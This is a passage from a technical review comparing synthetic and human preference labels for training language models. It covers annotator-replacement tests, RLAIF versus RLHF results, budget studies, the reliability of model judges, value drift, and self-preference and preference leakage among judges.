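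4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The allowance reflects how much cheaper a model is than a person, and it means a model can pass even if its labels are somewhat worse than those of the people it replaces. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. Suppose that on 100 pairs Ana is closer to the others 20 times, the model is closer 12 times, and they tie on the rest. The average difference is 0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.56. If Ana is a crowdworker, t is −0.4 and the model does not win. If she is an expert, t is −2.1 and the model wins before the correction is applied.

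Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of them with some version of the prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, the only dataset in which annotators compare two chatbot conversations. GPT-4o, the best model, matched the majority of the experts on 68% of items but did not win against any of them. MT-Bench is public and may have been in the models' training data, which should have made the test easier. But each item had only about two labels on average, so the test often compared GPT-4o and an expert with one other person. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones might pass.

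Choosing careless human annotators can also distort the result, because a fairly poor model can beat them. Calderon and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report how well the annotators agreed and to use an allowance below 0.1 when agreement is low.

Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible model under their scoring always gives the majority label. Such a model would be an excellent source of training labels, but it would be a problem for anyone trying to repeat a published experiment, because it would be far more consistent than real annotators. AlpacaFarm's single GPT-4 annotator was misleading for the same reason.

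### What AltRA-Test changes

The alternative annotator test requires the same few people to label many of the same items, which rarely happens in large preference datasets. HelpSteer3 had thousands of annotators, and some datasets don't record who gave which label. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Each item needs at least three human labels, but they can come from anyone.

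The program draws a random sample of items, with repeats allowed, and three human labels for each. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha, replaces one label per item with the model's, and calculates alpha again. It does this several hundred times. The model passes if alpha falls by less than a set margin in about 95% of the samples. With three labels per item, the margin is

0.1 × (1 − human alpha)

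so the test allows a larger drop where people disagree more. On MultiPref, human alpha is 0.28 and the margin is about 0.07. Replacing one label with Gemini 3.1 Pro's raised alpha to 0.33, while using GPT-5.6 Terra's lowered it to 0.24.

In simulations, the test accepted 88% of models that were more accurate than the human annotators when it used 100 items, and 98% when it used 200. In both cases, it accepted fewer than 5% of the less accurate models. On CIFAR-10H, a set of images with known correct labels, it accepted eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 less accurate ones.

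Across 20 datasets and 18 models, 35% of the model-dataset combinations passed with a standard prompt and 47% with the best prompt for each model. Whether a combination passed depended more on the dataset than on the model, so a pass on one task is weak evidence of a pass on another.

The test is of limited use for preferences because people often disagree strongly about them. When human alpha is below 0.1, the margin is wide enough for a model that labels at random to pass. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2. Of their five preference datasets, only MultiPref qualifies. The other four, which cover images, web pages, videos and speech, have alphas between 0.01 and 0.12.

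A pass also applies only to the people in the sample. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when compared with the whole pool of annotators, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx annotators. The test can't detect errors that people and the model share. If both prefer longer answers regardless of content, replacing a person with the model won't reduce agreement.

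Omar and colleagues also describe a two-sided version, which rejects a model if it raises agreement by more than the margin. This suits someone repeating an experiment better, because it rules out judges that are too consistent. But it requires far more items. In simulations, it accepted a model exactly as noisy as the human annotators only 36% of the time with 200 items and 52% with 300.

### Comparing whole datasets

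A judge can pass both tests on prompts and answers that look nothing like those in the original dataset. Shen and colleagues, who flipped labels in four public datasets, also trained reward models on those datasets to measure other properties of the data. A researcher could take the same measurements on a substitute and its original to see whether they match, though Shen and colleagues did not set out to check substitutes.

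One study measured the effect of scale by training models on increasingly large samples of each preference dataset. PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, gained the most from each doubling, between 2.4% and 4.7% depending on the model. Training on 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF examples produced better RewardBench results than training on 140,000 from Anthropic's HH. A substitute dataset can therefore be the same size as the original but contain much more or much less useful information.

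Shen and colleagues flipped labels to measure noise. With 30% of labels flipped, reward models trained on HH kept 79% to 93% of their best accuracy, while those trained on UltraFeedback kept 93% to 95%. As the share of flipped labels rose, the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, and this happened sooner with HH. The researchers suspect that HH's labels were noisier to begin with. An UltraFeedback-style substitute for HH would probably have a different level of noise, which matters for any result that depends on noise.

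One measure of information content is how similar the two answers in each pair are, based on numerical representations of the text. HH has many more pairs of similar answers than UltraFeedback. Training only on dissimilar pairs often helped the smallest reward model, which had 350 million parameters, but made little difference to the larger ones. A mismatch in similarity may therefore matter for some models and not others.

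Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, plot each prompt by the average quality of its answers and by how much their quality varies. Comparing a substitute's map with one of human-labelled data would show whether the substitute has too few close pairs or too many poor answers. Lee and colleagues also use the model-generated quality scores to flag labels that look wrong. When the scores disagree with a human label, the person may have made a mistake, or the label may record a preference that the model's scores don't reflect. A substitute should reproduce such preferences, so removing every flagged label would make the data less faithful to human judgement.

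### Recovering the principles behind the labels

These measurements describe a dataset but don't show what its annotators liked. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) try to recover those preferences as a short list of written principles. Their method reverses Constitutional AI, which starts with principles and produces labels. It looks for the list, up to a maximum length, that best enables a language model to reproduce the original labels.

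The model proposes rules that would explain the choice in each individual pair, such as "select the more polite output". A program groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each remaining rule to the whole dataset, and the program keeps those that predict more labels correctly than incorrectly and apply to at least 10% of pairs. The final step tests whether a model that follows the rules that were kept can reproduce the labels on new pairs.

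To check that the lists of principles reflected the data rather than the model's existing preferences, Findeis and colleagues reversed the human labels in a set of AlpacaEval comparisons. Without a list, GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed labels. With principles recovered from 65 pairs, it matched 66% of the reversed labels on 65 other pairs.

Two Cornell researchers improved the method and tested it on three kinds of labels. In *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025), Henneking and Beger compare the recovered principles with irrelevant ones, such as preferring cats to dogs:

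| Source of the labels | Irrelevant principles | Original method | Best improved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o rewrites based on five known principles | 62.50% | 92.00% | 94.00% |
| GPT-4's scores in UltraFeedback, clear differences only | 46.95% | 71.20% | 76.20% |
| People's choices in Anthropic's harmlessness data | 56.60% | 60.65% | 60.75% |

The method works well when a model made the labels, but on human labels the recovered principles beat irrelevant ones by only about four points. Noise in the human data may explain much of this small margin. If Anthropic's workers picked the majority's choice about 76% of the time, as the formula for q suggests, no list of principles could score much higher than that. The workers may also have had preferences that a few short rules can't express.

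Principle recovery is therefore more useful for inspecting a synthetic substitute than for describing the human-labelled original. For instance, if the principles recovered from a substitute include "select the longer answer", its maker has found a problem that might not show up in figures for agreement with human judgement.

Comparing two recovered lists of principles directly is less reliable. Findeis and colleagues describe a list as a "lossy" summary of the data, and different lists can reproduce the same labels equally well. Asking a model to compare the lists doesn't help much. When Henneking and Beger had a model rate the similarity of lists from 1 to 10, it gave identical lists an average of 5.8. A better test would be to recover principles from one dataset and measure how many labels they predict in the other.

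### Training on one dataset and testing on the other

A transfer test does the same with a reward model, which can learn preferences that nobody has put into words. The reward model needs to be tested on a different dataset as well as its own, because it could score 95% on held-out synthetic pairs by learning the judge's habits. Le and colleagues point out that held-out pairs show whether the model learned the preferences in its source, while a different dataset shows whether what it learned still works with other prompts and styles of answer.

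A researcher can check a synthetic substitute by training one reward model on it and another on part of the original human-labelled dataset, then testing both on the rest of the original. For a fair test, the researcher should not use any pairs from the original to make the substitute, train its reward model or tune that model's settings.

A third reward model, trained on an unrelated human dataset, provides a baseline for the result. On Anthropic Helpful, for example, Le and colleagues report 72.6% for a reward model trained on the same dataset and 61.0% for one trained on HelpSteer3. A synthetic substitute that also reached 61% would be no better by this measure than HelpSteer3, while one that reached 70% would have captured most of what a reward model can learn from the original.

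Reward models should be tested in both directions, by training on the human data and testing on the substitute, and then the reverse. If the substitute contains only easy pairs, a reward model trained on the human data will do well on it, but one trained on the substitute will do worse on the human data, where many of the choices are close. Good results in both directions are the best evidence available from the data alone, but they don't guarantee that training methods would rank in the same order on both datasets.

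### When the original cannot be seen

Outsiders can't run a transfer test for InstructGPT, ChatGPT or Llama 2 because they don't have the original labels. They can instead check synthetic data against the developer's published statistics, its instructions to annotators, if available, and new labels from other people.

Published statistics can rule out some substitutes. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so a dataset in which simulated annotators agree 95% of the time clearly differs from InstructGPT's. Shen and colleagues note that Meta's reward models for Llama 2 were still improving at 2.9 million examples. If a reward model's accuracy on a substitute stops improving after 10,000 pairs, the substitute's labels are probably simpler than Meta's.

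Matching these numbers is easy and proves little, because they measure only how consistent the labellers were, not what they preferred. An agreement of 73% corresponds to annotators who each pick the majority's choice 84% of the time. A researcher could therefore get 73% agreement from any perfectly consistent judge by flipping 16% of its labels at random for each simulated annotator. This works just as well for a judge that always picks the longer answer as for one that favours accuracy.

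A researcher can give the judge model and new human annotators the same written instructions that the original annotators received. But some instructions, like Anthropic's, leave much to the annotators' judgement, and even detailed ones omit what annotators learn on the job, such as the answers OpenAI's researchers gave to their labellers' questions.

New human labels are the most useful evidence, and a small sample is affordable. At Banerjee and colleagues' estimate of $1.30 per comparison, having three people label 100 pairs costs about $390. That is enough to run AltRA-Test to see whether the judge can replace these people on these pairs, but not enough for a precise comparison with the published agreement. With 100 pairs, 73% agreement between two annotators has a standard error of 4.4 points, so anything from about 64% to 82% would be compatible with InstructGPT's figure. If agreement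 falls outside that range, the cause could be the annotators, the prompts or the answers.

This evidence includes no labels from the original dataset, so it cannot directly establish that the substitute is faithful to it. The new annotators may have different preferences from OpenAI's contractors, and they compare different answers to different prompts. The researcher can measure how well the judge agrees with the new annotators, but not how well it would have agreed with the contractors.

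Rebuilding a public dataset with the same recipe would give only a rough estimate of the error. That estimate might be too low, because the judge's training data could have included the public labels but is much less likely to have included labels that a company kept private.

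## How do models trained on synthetic preferences differ from those trained on human ones?

A transfer test compares datasets through their reward models, but most developers care about the finished student. *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a 2023 Google paper, compared students directly. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model supplies the labels that people supply in RLHF. The researchers had the largest PaLM 2 model relabel OpenAI's summary comparisons and Anthropic's HH data. They trained one reward model on the new labels and another on the human ones, then used each reward model to train a small PaLM 2 student and had people judge the students' answers.

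| Task | Reward model accuracy, human labels | Reward model accuracy, model labels | Student, human labels | Student, model labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 79.3% | 74.2% | 73% | 71% |
| Helpfulness | 76.0% | 67.8% | 64% | 63% |
| Harmlessness | 72.1% | 69.7% | 76% | 88% |

The accuracy columns show how often each reward model predicted held-out human choices. The student columns give win rates against the SFT model for the first two tasks and the share of harmless replies for the third. When people compared the two students directly, they preferred the one trained on model labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpfulness, or 47% and 50% after correcting for length. The lead in harmlessness is harder to interpret because evaluators marked each reply only as harmless or harmful, and a student that refused every request would score 100%.

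On all three tasks, reward models trained on PaLM 2's labels predicted human choices less accurately than those trained on human labels, but the language models trained with them did as well or better. In another test on summaries, training with a reward model that had 77.9% accuracy gave a worse language model than training with one that had 74.2%. Judging synthetic labels by how well their reward models predict human choices can therefore make them look like a worse substitute than they are. In AlpacaFarm, however, people preferred the models trained on human labels.

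In other projects, some of the gains credited to AI feedback had other causes. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers often used a weaker model such as GPT-3.5 to write the SFT answers and GPT-4 to give the feedback. When GPT-4 wrote the SFT answers instead, SFT alone beat existing pipelines that added reinforcement learning. Google's comparison avoids this problem because only the labels differed. Researchers who replace the whole dataset have to separate the effect of better answers from the effect of the labels.

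### What a fixed budget buys

Banerjee and colleagues replaced the whole dataset and asked how a developer should spend a fixed budget. They trained three base models, Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to hold helpful conversations and summarise Reddit posts. Each model went through SFT on the chosen answers and then DPO on the pairs.

The synthetic pairs imitate the form of Anthropic's HH and OpenAI's TL;DR data. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model generated them. For helpfulness, it wrote both sides of a conversation, using an invented persona for the user, and two versions of the last reply. For summarisation, it wrote a Reddit-style post and two summaries. Qwen3 32B then compared each pair 32 times with the order shuffled, and the majority choice became the label, a method taken from *Generative Reward Models* by Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024). Filters for length, repetition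 and stock phrases removed about half of the generated text, leaving roughly 105,000 helpfulness pairs and 110,000 summarisation pairs.

A synthetic pair cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarisation, compared with an estimated $1.30 for a human one. Judging accounted for $1,053 of the $1,068 spent on the helpfulness data. Using a single vote per pair would have cut the price to about $0.0005 and changed only about 8% of the labels, since single votes matched the majority 91.9% of the time on average. These prices cover running the models but not the human-written and GPT-4o answers the generator had been trained on, which somebody else had paid for.

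The team tried budgets from $100 to $1,000 for both kinds of data, plus $13,000 for human data. For helpfulness, $100 buys 76 human pairs or about 9,800 synthetic ones. Synthetic data produced most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars. After that, the win rate levelled off for Llama and Qwen, while Olmo's fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget reached $1,000, as the share of its replies that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.

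Students trained on HelpSteer3's human preference pairs barely improved on their base models at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, enough for 10,000 human pairs, they overtook the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. Human data never outperformed synthetic data at equal cost, and this held across the prices Banerjee and colleagues tested, from $1.00 to $1.60 per human pair.

On summarisation, human data did not catch up at any budget. Llama reached a win rate of 72% with synthetic data and 59% with $13,000 of human comparisons. For Qwen, a little human data did harm:

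| Human summary pairs | Cost | Qwen's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 76 | $100 | 33% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 52% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

Qwen could already summarise before training, and Banerjee and colleagues suspect that training on a small dataset damaged this ability and that more data was needed to improve it. Olmo and Llama started with win rates near zero, so their win rates could hardly fall.

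Price alone cannot explain the summarisation result. The first $100 of synthetic data, about 5,200 pairs, produced most of the improvement, while 10,000 human pairs still fell short of the synthetic peak. Each synthetic pair therefore improved the student more, at least according to the judge. The labels probably don't explain this, since Google's researchers found that human and model labels on the same summaries led to equally good students. The human and synthetic data differ much more in their answers. TL;DR's summaries come from Reddit users and 2020 models, and SFT trains the student to imitate them. HelpSteer3's answers come from much newer models, which may be why human data could catch up on helpfulness.

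The early plateau also comes from one particular setup. A single 8-billion-parameter generator wrote all the synthetic answers, and Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger one might raise the peak. They also used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights in each student, so training all the weights might produce different curves.

### Mixed data and Reddit votes

Human and synthetic data improve student models at different rates, so mixing them might combine an early gain with a higher peak. Banerjee and colleagues tested this with $13,000 budgets, spending 95% to 99% on human data. Synthetic pairs are so cheap that 1% of the budget still buys more helpfulness pairs than the other 99% spent on human ones.

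Mixing human and synthetic pairs nearly always gave a lower average win rate than using the better source alone, and sometimes a lower one than using either alone. Llama's mixed summarisation runs scored between 52% and 56%, although they included at least 9,500 human pairs, almost as many as the pure human run that scored 59%, so adding between 6,700 and 33,500 synthetic pairs made the student worse. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that mixing dilutes the better source, but this doesn't explain why some mixed runs did worse than either source alone. The two sets of summaries may have given the student conflicting training signals. Mixed training led to unusually short summaries, averaging 37 tokens, compared with 92 after synthetic training and 213 after human training.

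*RLAIF vs. RLHF* also found no benefit from combining the two kinds of labels. A student trained on both beat the SFT model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for one trained on human labels alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Both studies pooled the data without identifying which pairs needed a human label, so their results are not evidence against using human labels selectively. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues train a program to send each pair to either a person or a model, and report better annotation quality as a result.

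SHP did worse than any mixture. Training on its Reddit comments made all three models less helpful than their untrained baseline. The team had already restricted the data to four question-and-answer forums, allowed one pair per post and required the preferred comment to have more than twice the other's score.

Banerjee and colleagues offer three likely reasons. Comments can earn votes for being funny or visible as well as for giving good advice. They are also written for a forum, so SFT on them moves the student away from the style of a chatbot. Finally, SHP-trained students varied most in the length of their answers, which suggests that the data gave them no consistent target. The experiment cannot separate these causes, but the second seems important because the judge compared every reply with one from Anthropic's assistant, so a student that had learned to write excellent forum comments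 might still have lost.

Anthropic's HH data ranked between HelpSteer3 and SHP, even though the test prompts came from the same source as HH. This result deserves less weight because the paper's appendix lists HH as a test set and template but not as training data. If it is right, matching the test's topic is not enough to make a human dataset effective.

### Can the judge's verdict be trusted?

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was the judge for all the win rates in the budget study. To check its judgements, two authors each labelled 50 comparisons per task, following the same instructions. They also compared it with a second judge, Qwen3.8 27B, on 2,048 comparisons for each of five students per task. The table shows agreement, with Cohen's kappa in brackets.

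| Annotators compared | Helpfulness | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| The two authors | 80% (0.58) | 60% (0.21) |
| First author and judge | 72% (0.43) | 78% (0.56) |
| Second author and judge | 76% (0.50) | 66% (0.30) |
| Judge and second judge | 84% (0.44) | 66% (0.30) |

On helpfulness, the kappa between the two judges (0.44) is almost the same as that between the first author and gpt-oss-20b (0.43), although the judges agreed on 84% of prompts and the author and gpt-oss-20b on 72%. The kappas imply that chance agreement was about 71% for the first pair and 51% for the second. Lopsided results would explain this difference. If each judge preferred the student's answer to the reference on 83% of prompts, they would agree about 72% of the time even if each picked those prompts at random. The 84% is therefore little stronger evidence for the judge's reliability than the 72%.

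On summarisation, the human judgements are a weak standard for checking the judge. The two authors agreed on 60% of 50 items, with a standard error of about seven points, so their true rate of agreement may be no better than chance. The judge agreed with each author more often than they agreed with each other, but it is hard to validate a judge against people who don't share a standard. The authors also used the judge's instructions, so the check tests how well the judge applied them, not whether ordinary readers would have chosen the same summaries.

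The prompts for labelling the synthetic summaries and for scoring the finished students open with the same question and share three criteria: coverage, accuracy and coherence. The synthetic-trained students were therefore trained on nearly the same criteria as they were tested on. The scoring prompt also tells the judge to penalise summaries that are padded or longer than the post, which puts students with long, rambling output at a disadvantage. Length is less likely to explain the helpfulness results, because judges often favour long answers and the synthetic-trained students averaged 82 tokens, against 288 for those trained on HelpSteer3.

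Synthetic data's early lead on helpfulness is still plausible, since a student can learn little from 76 pairs. The claim that human summaries never catch up has weaker support. A difference of 13 points over 2,048 prompts is far too large to be chance, but it could come from a preference shared by the judge and the synthetic data.

Studies that also used human judges suggest that model judges usually identify the better model but are less reliable about how much better it is. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the majority vote of four model judges gave a trained student model 63.3% wins and 13.3% losses against the same model before training. The human majority vote gave it 50.7% wins and 8.7% losses, with far more ties. Excluding ties, the student won 83% of comparisons with model judges and 85% with human judges. The sample was small and the human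 judges were not experts, but they seem to have disagreed with the model judges mainly about whether the responses differed enough to pick a winner.

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) compares human and synthetic labels more directly. Its synthetic labels come from a probe, a single-layer classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. In a small human evaluation on Anthropic's HH data, people preferred a student model trained on the probe's labels to one trained on 50,000 original human labels. Human and model judges agreed on which model was better in all six comparisons. HH's labels are noisy, so cleaner labels could well produce a better student.

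### Length and variety

Two student models with equal win rates can still write very differently. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) had 12 models answer prompts from Dolly, a public collection of about 15,000 questions and tasks with human-written answers. The models' answers were about three times as long as the human ones and overlapped more in wording, and their vocabulary grew more slowly as text accumulated. Differences in meaning were small, perhaps because a factual question has a limited number of possible answers.

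Training on another model's answers can lengthen a student's answers without simply matching them to its teacher's length. In *LLM See, LLM Do*, Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 and Mixtral models on each other's answers to 52,000 ordinary prompts. Llama 2 7B's answers more than doubled in length after it learned from Mixtral, and Mixtral's more than doubled after it learned from Llama 2 7B, so the two students cannot both have been moving towards their teacher's usual length. Models trained on their own answers changed less, and their answers became slightly shorter.

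Length is also one of the easier properties to control. Banerjee and colleagues filtered their synthetic conversations to match the lengths in Anthropic's data, and their student models wrote shorter answers than those trained on human-labelled data. A researcher building a substitute should do the same, because a difference in length could otherwise be mistaken for a difference between human and model preferences.

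Variety is harder to restore. Schaffelder and Gatt fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on three versions of the Dolly answers, then used perplexity to measure how predictable its output was to the original model. Perplexity is 1 for text that a model predicts with certainty and 2 if each token is as uncertain as a coin toss. The average was 1.30 for the original model's own answers, 1.26 after training on answers from one Llama model, 1.38 after training on answers from four different models, and 2.68 after training on human answers.

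Using several generators therefore helped, but recovered only a small part of the difference. The experiment used SFT alone, so it doesn't show what DPO on synthetic labels would do. The result is directly relevant to any pipeline that starts with SFT on the chosen synthetic answers, as Banerjee and colleagues' did.

### A taste for the teacher's family

Students can also come to prefer particular models' writing when they act as judges. Shimabucoro and colleagues asked their students to choose between pairs of answers from different models. After Mixtral had trained on Llama 2's answers, it chose answers from Llama-based models 4.4 percentage points more often, and its agreement with people fell by 9.9 points. After Llama 2 had trained on Mixtral's answers, it chose answers from Mixtral-based models 2.3 points more often, and its agreement with people rose by 4.6 points. Part of Llama 2's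 shift may be an improvement in judgement, because Mixtral was the better model and people may also have preferred its answers.

The study used only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so the students were not trained on preference labels. They acquired the preference by learning to imitate their teacher's writing. This can contribute to preference leakage, in which a judge gives inflated scores to a student trained on data from a model related to the judge.

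Human-written data had the opposite effect in Schaffelder and Gatt's experiment. They asked their fine-tuned student models to choose between news summaries, showing each pair in both orders. They then measured the gap between each student's average scores for model-written and human-written summaries, where zero means no preference.

| Training answers | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
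| None (original model) | 0.558 | 0.620 |
| One model of similar size | 0.368 | 0.613 |
| Four models of similar size | 0.309 | 0.608 |
| People | −0.013 | 0.498 |

After training on human answers, the 8B model gave every source almost exactly a 50% chance of winning, even though the sources included models of different quality. This looks fair, but a judge that had lost the ability to tell good summaries from bad would produce the same result. The 70B model still strongly preferred model-written summaries after training on human answers. Whether that is a bias depends on whether people would have preferred the human-written ones, which the experiment did not test.

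### Stances and refusals

The answers used for SFT also shape what a student says about contested topics. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked Llama 3 and Qwen3 models 550 questions during training, covering 11 topics such as abortion and immigration. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or staying neutral. Two authors checked 100 classifications and agreed with 92% of them.

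The study compared two SFT datasets whose answers both came from models. WildChat contains real users' conversations with ChatGPT, while Alpaca has synthetic instructions and answers. Among the examples related to the test questions, 72.3% of WildChat's answers were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. The trained models shifted toward the majority stance in their training data. Training on WildChat raised the probability that Llama 3B would give a neutral answer about immigration by 38 points, and most of the change came in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca raised its probability of a supportive answer by 15 points.

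Bhatia and colleagues link WildChat's neutrality to GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides. A model trained on its answers learns to do the same, even if nobody selected the data for neutrality. The prompts in the two datasets also differ, so this comparison can't show how much of the effect comes from the model that wrote the answers.

Preference training afterwards usually changed much less. With DPO on UltraFeedback, no stance moved by more than 13 points on the three topics in the paper's main table. Other methods produced larger shifts, including a 27-point rise in support on climate change under SimPO, so the paper's description of the change as minimal is a little strong. In both UltraFeedback and HH, the chosen and rejected answers tend to take similar positions and differ mostly in style, so they provide little signal that would shift the student model's stances.

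To test that explanation, the team made pairs that did differ in stance by having Qwen2.5 72B write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When the supportive answer was always labelled as chosen, DPO raised Llama 3B's probability of supporting immigration by 53 points and SimPO raised it by 15, while PPO left it unchanged. A strong KL penalty kept the PPO-trained model close to the SFT model, and weakening the penalty let it move further. According to Bhatia and colleagues, a 2026 study of Google's Gemini found that SFT plays a similarly large part in safety behaviour.

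A student trained on a substitute dataset can pick up the generator's stances and refusals from the answers, whichever ones the judge prefers. To test whether human and model labels lead to different values, a researcher needs pairs of answers that express different values, and should start both students from the same SFT model.

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* that labels, too, can pass on traits of the judge that are unrelated to the answers' content.

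### Losing the disagreement between people

Human datasets combine the choices of many people, whereas synthetic labels often come from one model. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) notes that human evaluators tend to have their own preferences. A single model's judgements are therefore likely to be more consistent. That consistency removes both noise and real differences of opinion. A speaker at ICML, a machine-learning conference, argued that annotators often disagree because they hold different viewpoints, not because they make mistakes.

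These differences can vary between groups of people. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) examines votes from public sites where people compare chatbots, and reports that groups differ substantially in which of two models they prefer. One of its sources, the HUMAINE leaderboard, has 174,000 votes and records voters' age, ethnicity, country and politics. A judge that matches the overall majority could therefore be wrong about what most members of a particular group prefer.

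The effect on training follows from the DPO formula. Suppose 60% of people prefer direct advice to a gentler answer, and the dataset contains many similar pairs, each labelled by a different person. The average loss is

−0.6 log σ(βΔ) − 0.4 log σ(−βΔ)

which is lowest when βΔ = log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. At that point the student's predicted preference is 60%, the same as people's. If a judge picks the direct answer 90% of the time, the lowest point moves to log 9, or 2.2. If a majority vote turns that into 100%, there is no lowest point, and the loss keeps falling as Δ grows.

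With β = 0.1, as in Banerjee and colleagues' study, fully optimising on the human labels would multiply the odds of the direct answer over the gentle one by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Fully optimising on the 90% judge's labels would multiply them by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. Training stops long before reaching that factor, but the judge's labels set a far more extreme target, and users who wanted the gentler answer become much less likely to get it.

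Keeping the judge's probabilities instead of a majority label, as Google's researchers did, reduces the problem but doesn't solve it, because those probabilities may not match how people divide over a pair of answers. The judge might give the direct answer a high probability when people are evenly split, or give near-equal probabilities to two answers that everyone ranks the same way.

### Personal preferences from invented people

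Developers can also deliberately add disagreement to synthetic data. In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) generated more than a million preferences from invented users and trained a model to adapt to individuals. Each training example lists a few of one user's choices, followed by a new question with two possible answers, and the model learns to favour the answer that user would choose. A real person can then label a few pairs of answers, which go into the prompt, and the model adapts without further training.

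The team spent most of its effort making the invented users different from one another but individually consistent. For the general question-answering task, it created 1,500 personas that varied in age, gender and location. Asking one model for ten answers to a question gave near-copies, with an average similarity of 0.96 on a scale where 1 is identical. When several models answered from different viewpoints, the average fell to 0.71. For a question about learning to cook, one answer might recommend online videos and another a cookbook or a class.

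Brief personas also made the labels inconsistent. If a description didn't mention diet, the judge might choose vegan recipes for a user in one pair and a steakhouse in the next. Singh and colleagues had GPT-4o make an arbitrary choice and add the missing detail to the persona, so that later labels would agree with it. After this, the entropy (unpredictability) of repeatedly sampled labels fell from 0.64 to 0.13, which for a single pair would be a change from a 66:34 split to about 97:3. They also discarded pairs on which the verdict changed with the order of the answers, and regenerated data when users disagreed too much for what the student learned from one to help with another.

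The trained model, based on Llama 3.2 3B, then answered questions for 50 real people recruited online and spread evenly across genders and continents. Over 11 questions, they preferred its personalised answers to the original model's 68.2% of the time, and to those of an SFT model trained on the same varied viewpoints 72.3% of the time. The reported margins of error, under two points, are probably too small because answers from the same person are not independent, but both results are well above 50%.

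The method beat the original model 82.6% of the time with simulated users. Its win rate was about 14 percentage points lower with real people, so the benefit shrank but did not disappear. This is good evidence that synthetic preferences can teach a model to adapt to a person. It doesn't show that they work as well as human preferences, because no student model in the human study was trained on preferences collected from people.

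Singh and colleagues also kept to harmless topics such as travel and left out questions about values, partly because a personalised model might reinforce users' existing views. PRISM-X did cover such questions, using people's real preferences, and found that personal profiles added little to pooled training. The two studies also differ in their models, methods and baselines, so it remains unclear whether invented users could replace real ones in an experiment about politics or religion, where a persona's age, gender and location predict the person's choices much less well.

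## What happens when related models write the data and judge the result?

A developer might use GPT-4o to answer 30,000 prompts, train a small student model to imitate the answers, and then use GPT-4o to compare the student with a rival model. GPT-4o's answers have a typical tone, layout and level of detail, which the student learns in training and GPT-4o favours when judging. The student's win rate can therefore rise even if people see no improvement.

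Three effects can inflate the score. In self-preference, a judge favours its own answers. In preference leakage, it favours a student model trained on its own output or a related model's. Shared errors occur when the judge makes the same mistakes as the model it is judging and so approves wrong answers, even without favouring related models. Choosing an unrelated judge prevents self-preference and most leakage, but it may do little to reduce shared errors.

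### Does a judge favour its own answers?

A judge that picks its own answers 70% of the time is unbiased if they are better 70% of the time. To separate bias from quality, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers. Stronger models chose their own answers more often, but largely because those answers were right. Some harmful self-preference remained, mostly on questions the judge had answered badly.

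Even that remainder may not be favouritism, because a judge that can't solve a problem may be guessing. To test this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took comparisons in which the judge's own answer was the worse one, replaced it with another model's equally bad answer, and reran the judge. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Gemma 2 27B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 43% and other models' wrong answers 42%, so it hardly favoured itself. Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers 65% and other models' 42%.

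Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. The rest was concentrated in certain models and tasks, and larger models tended to show more of it. The control is weaker on open-ended tasks, where other language models decided which answer was worse. It also matches answers only by outcome, so some replacements may have come from the judge's own family. In that case, the control would hide any favouritism towards related models.

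*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured family favouritism directly. Models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judged one another's answers, and no model judged its own. Each family's share is the average support it received across all comparisons, where 50% means no preference.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Own judge's average support for the others | Other judges' average support for this family |
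|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 46.0% | 54.4% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 50.1% | 42.1% |

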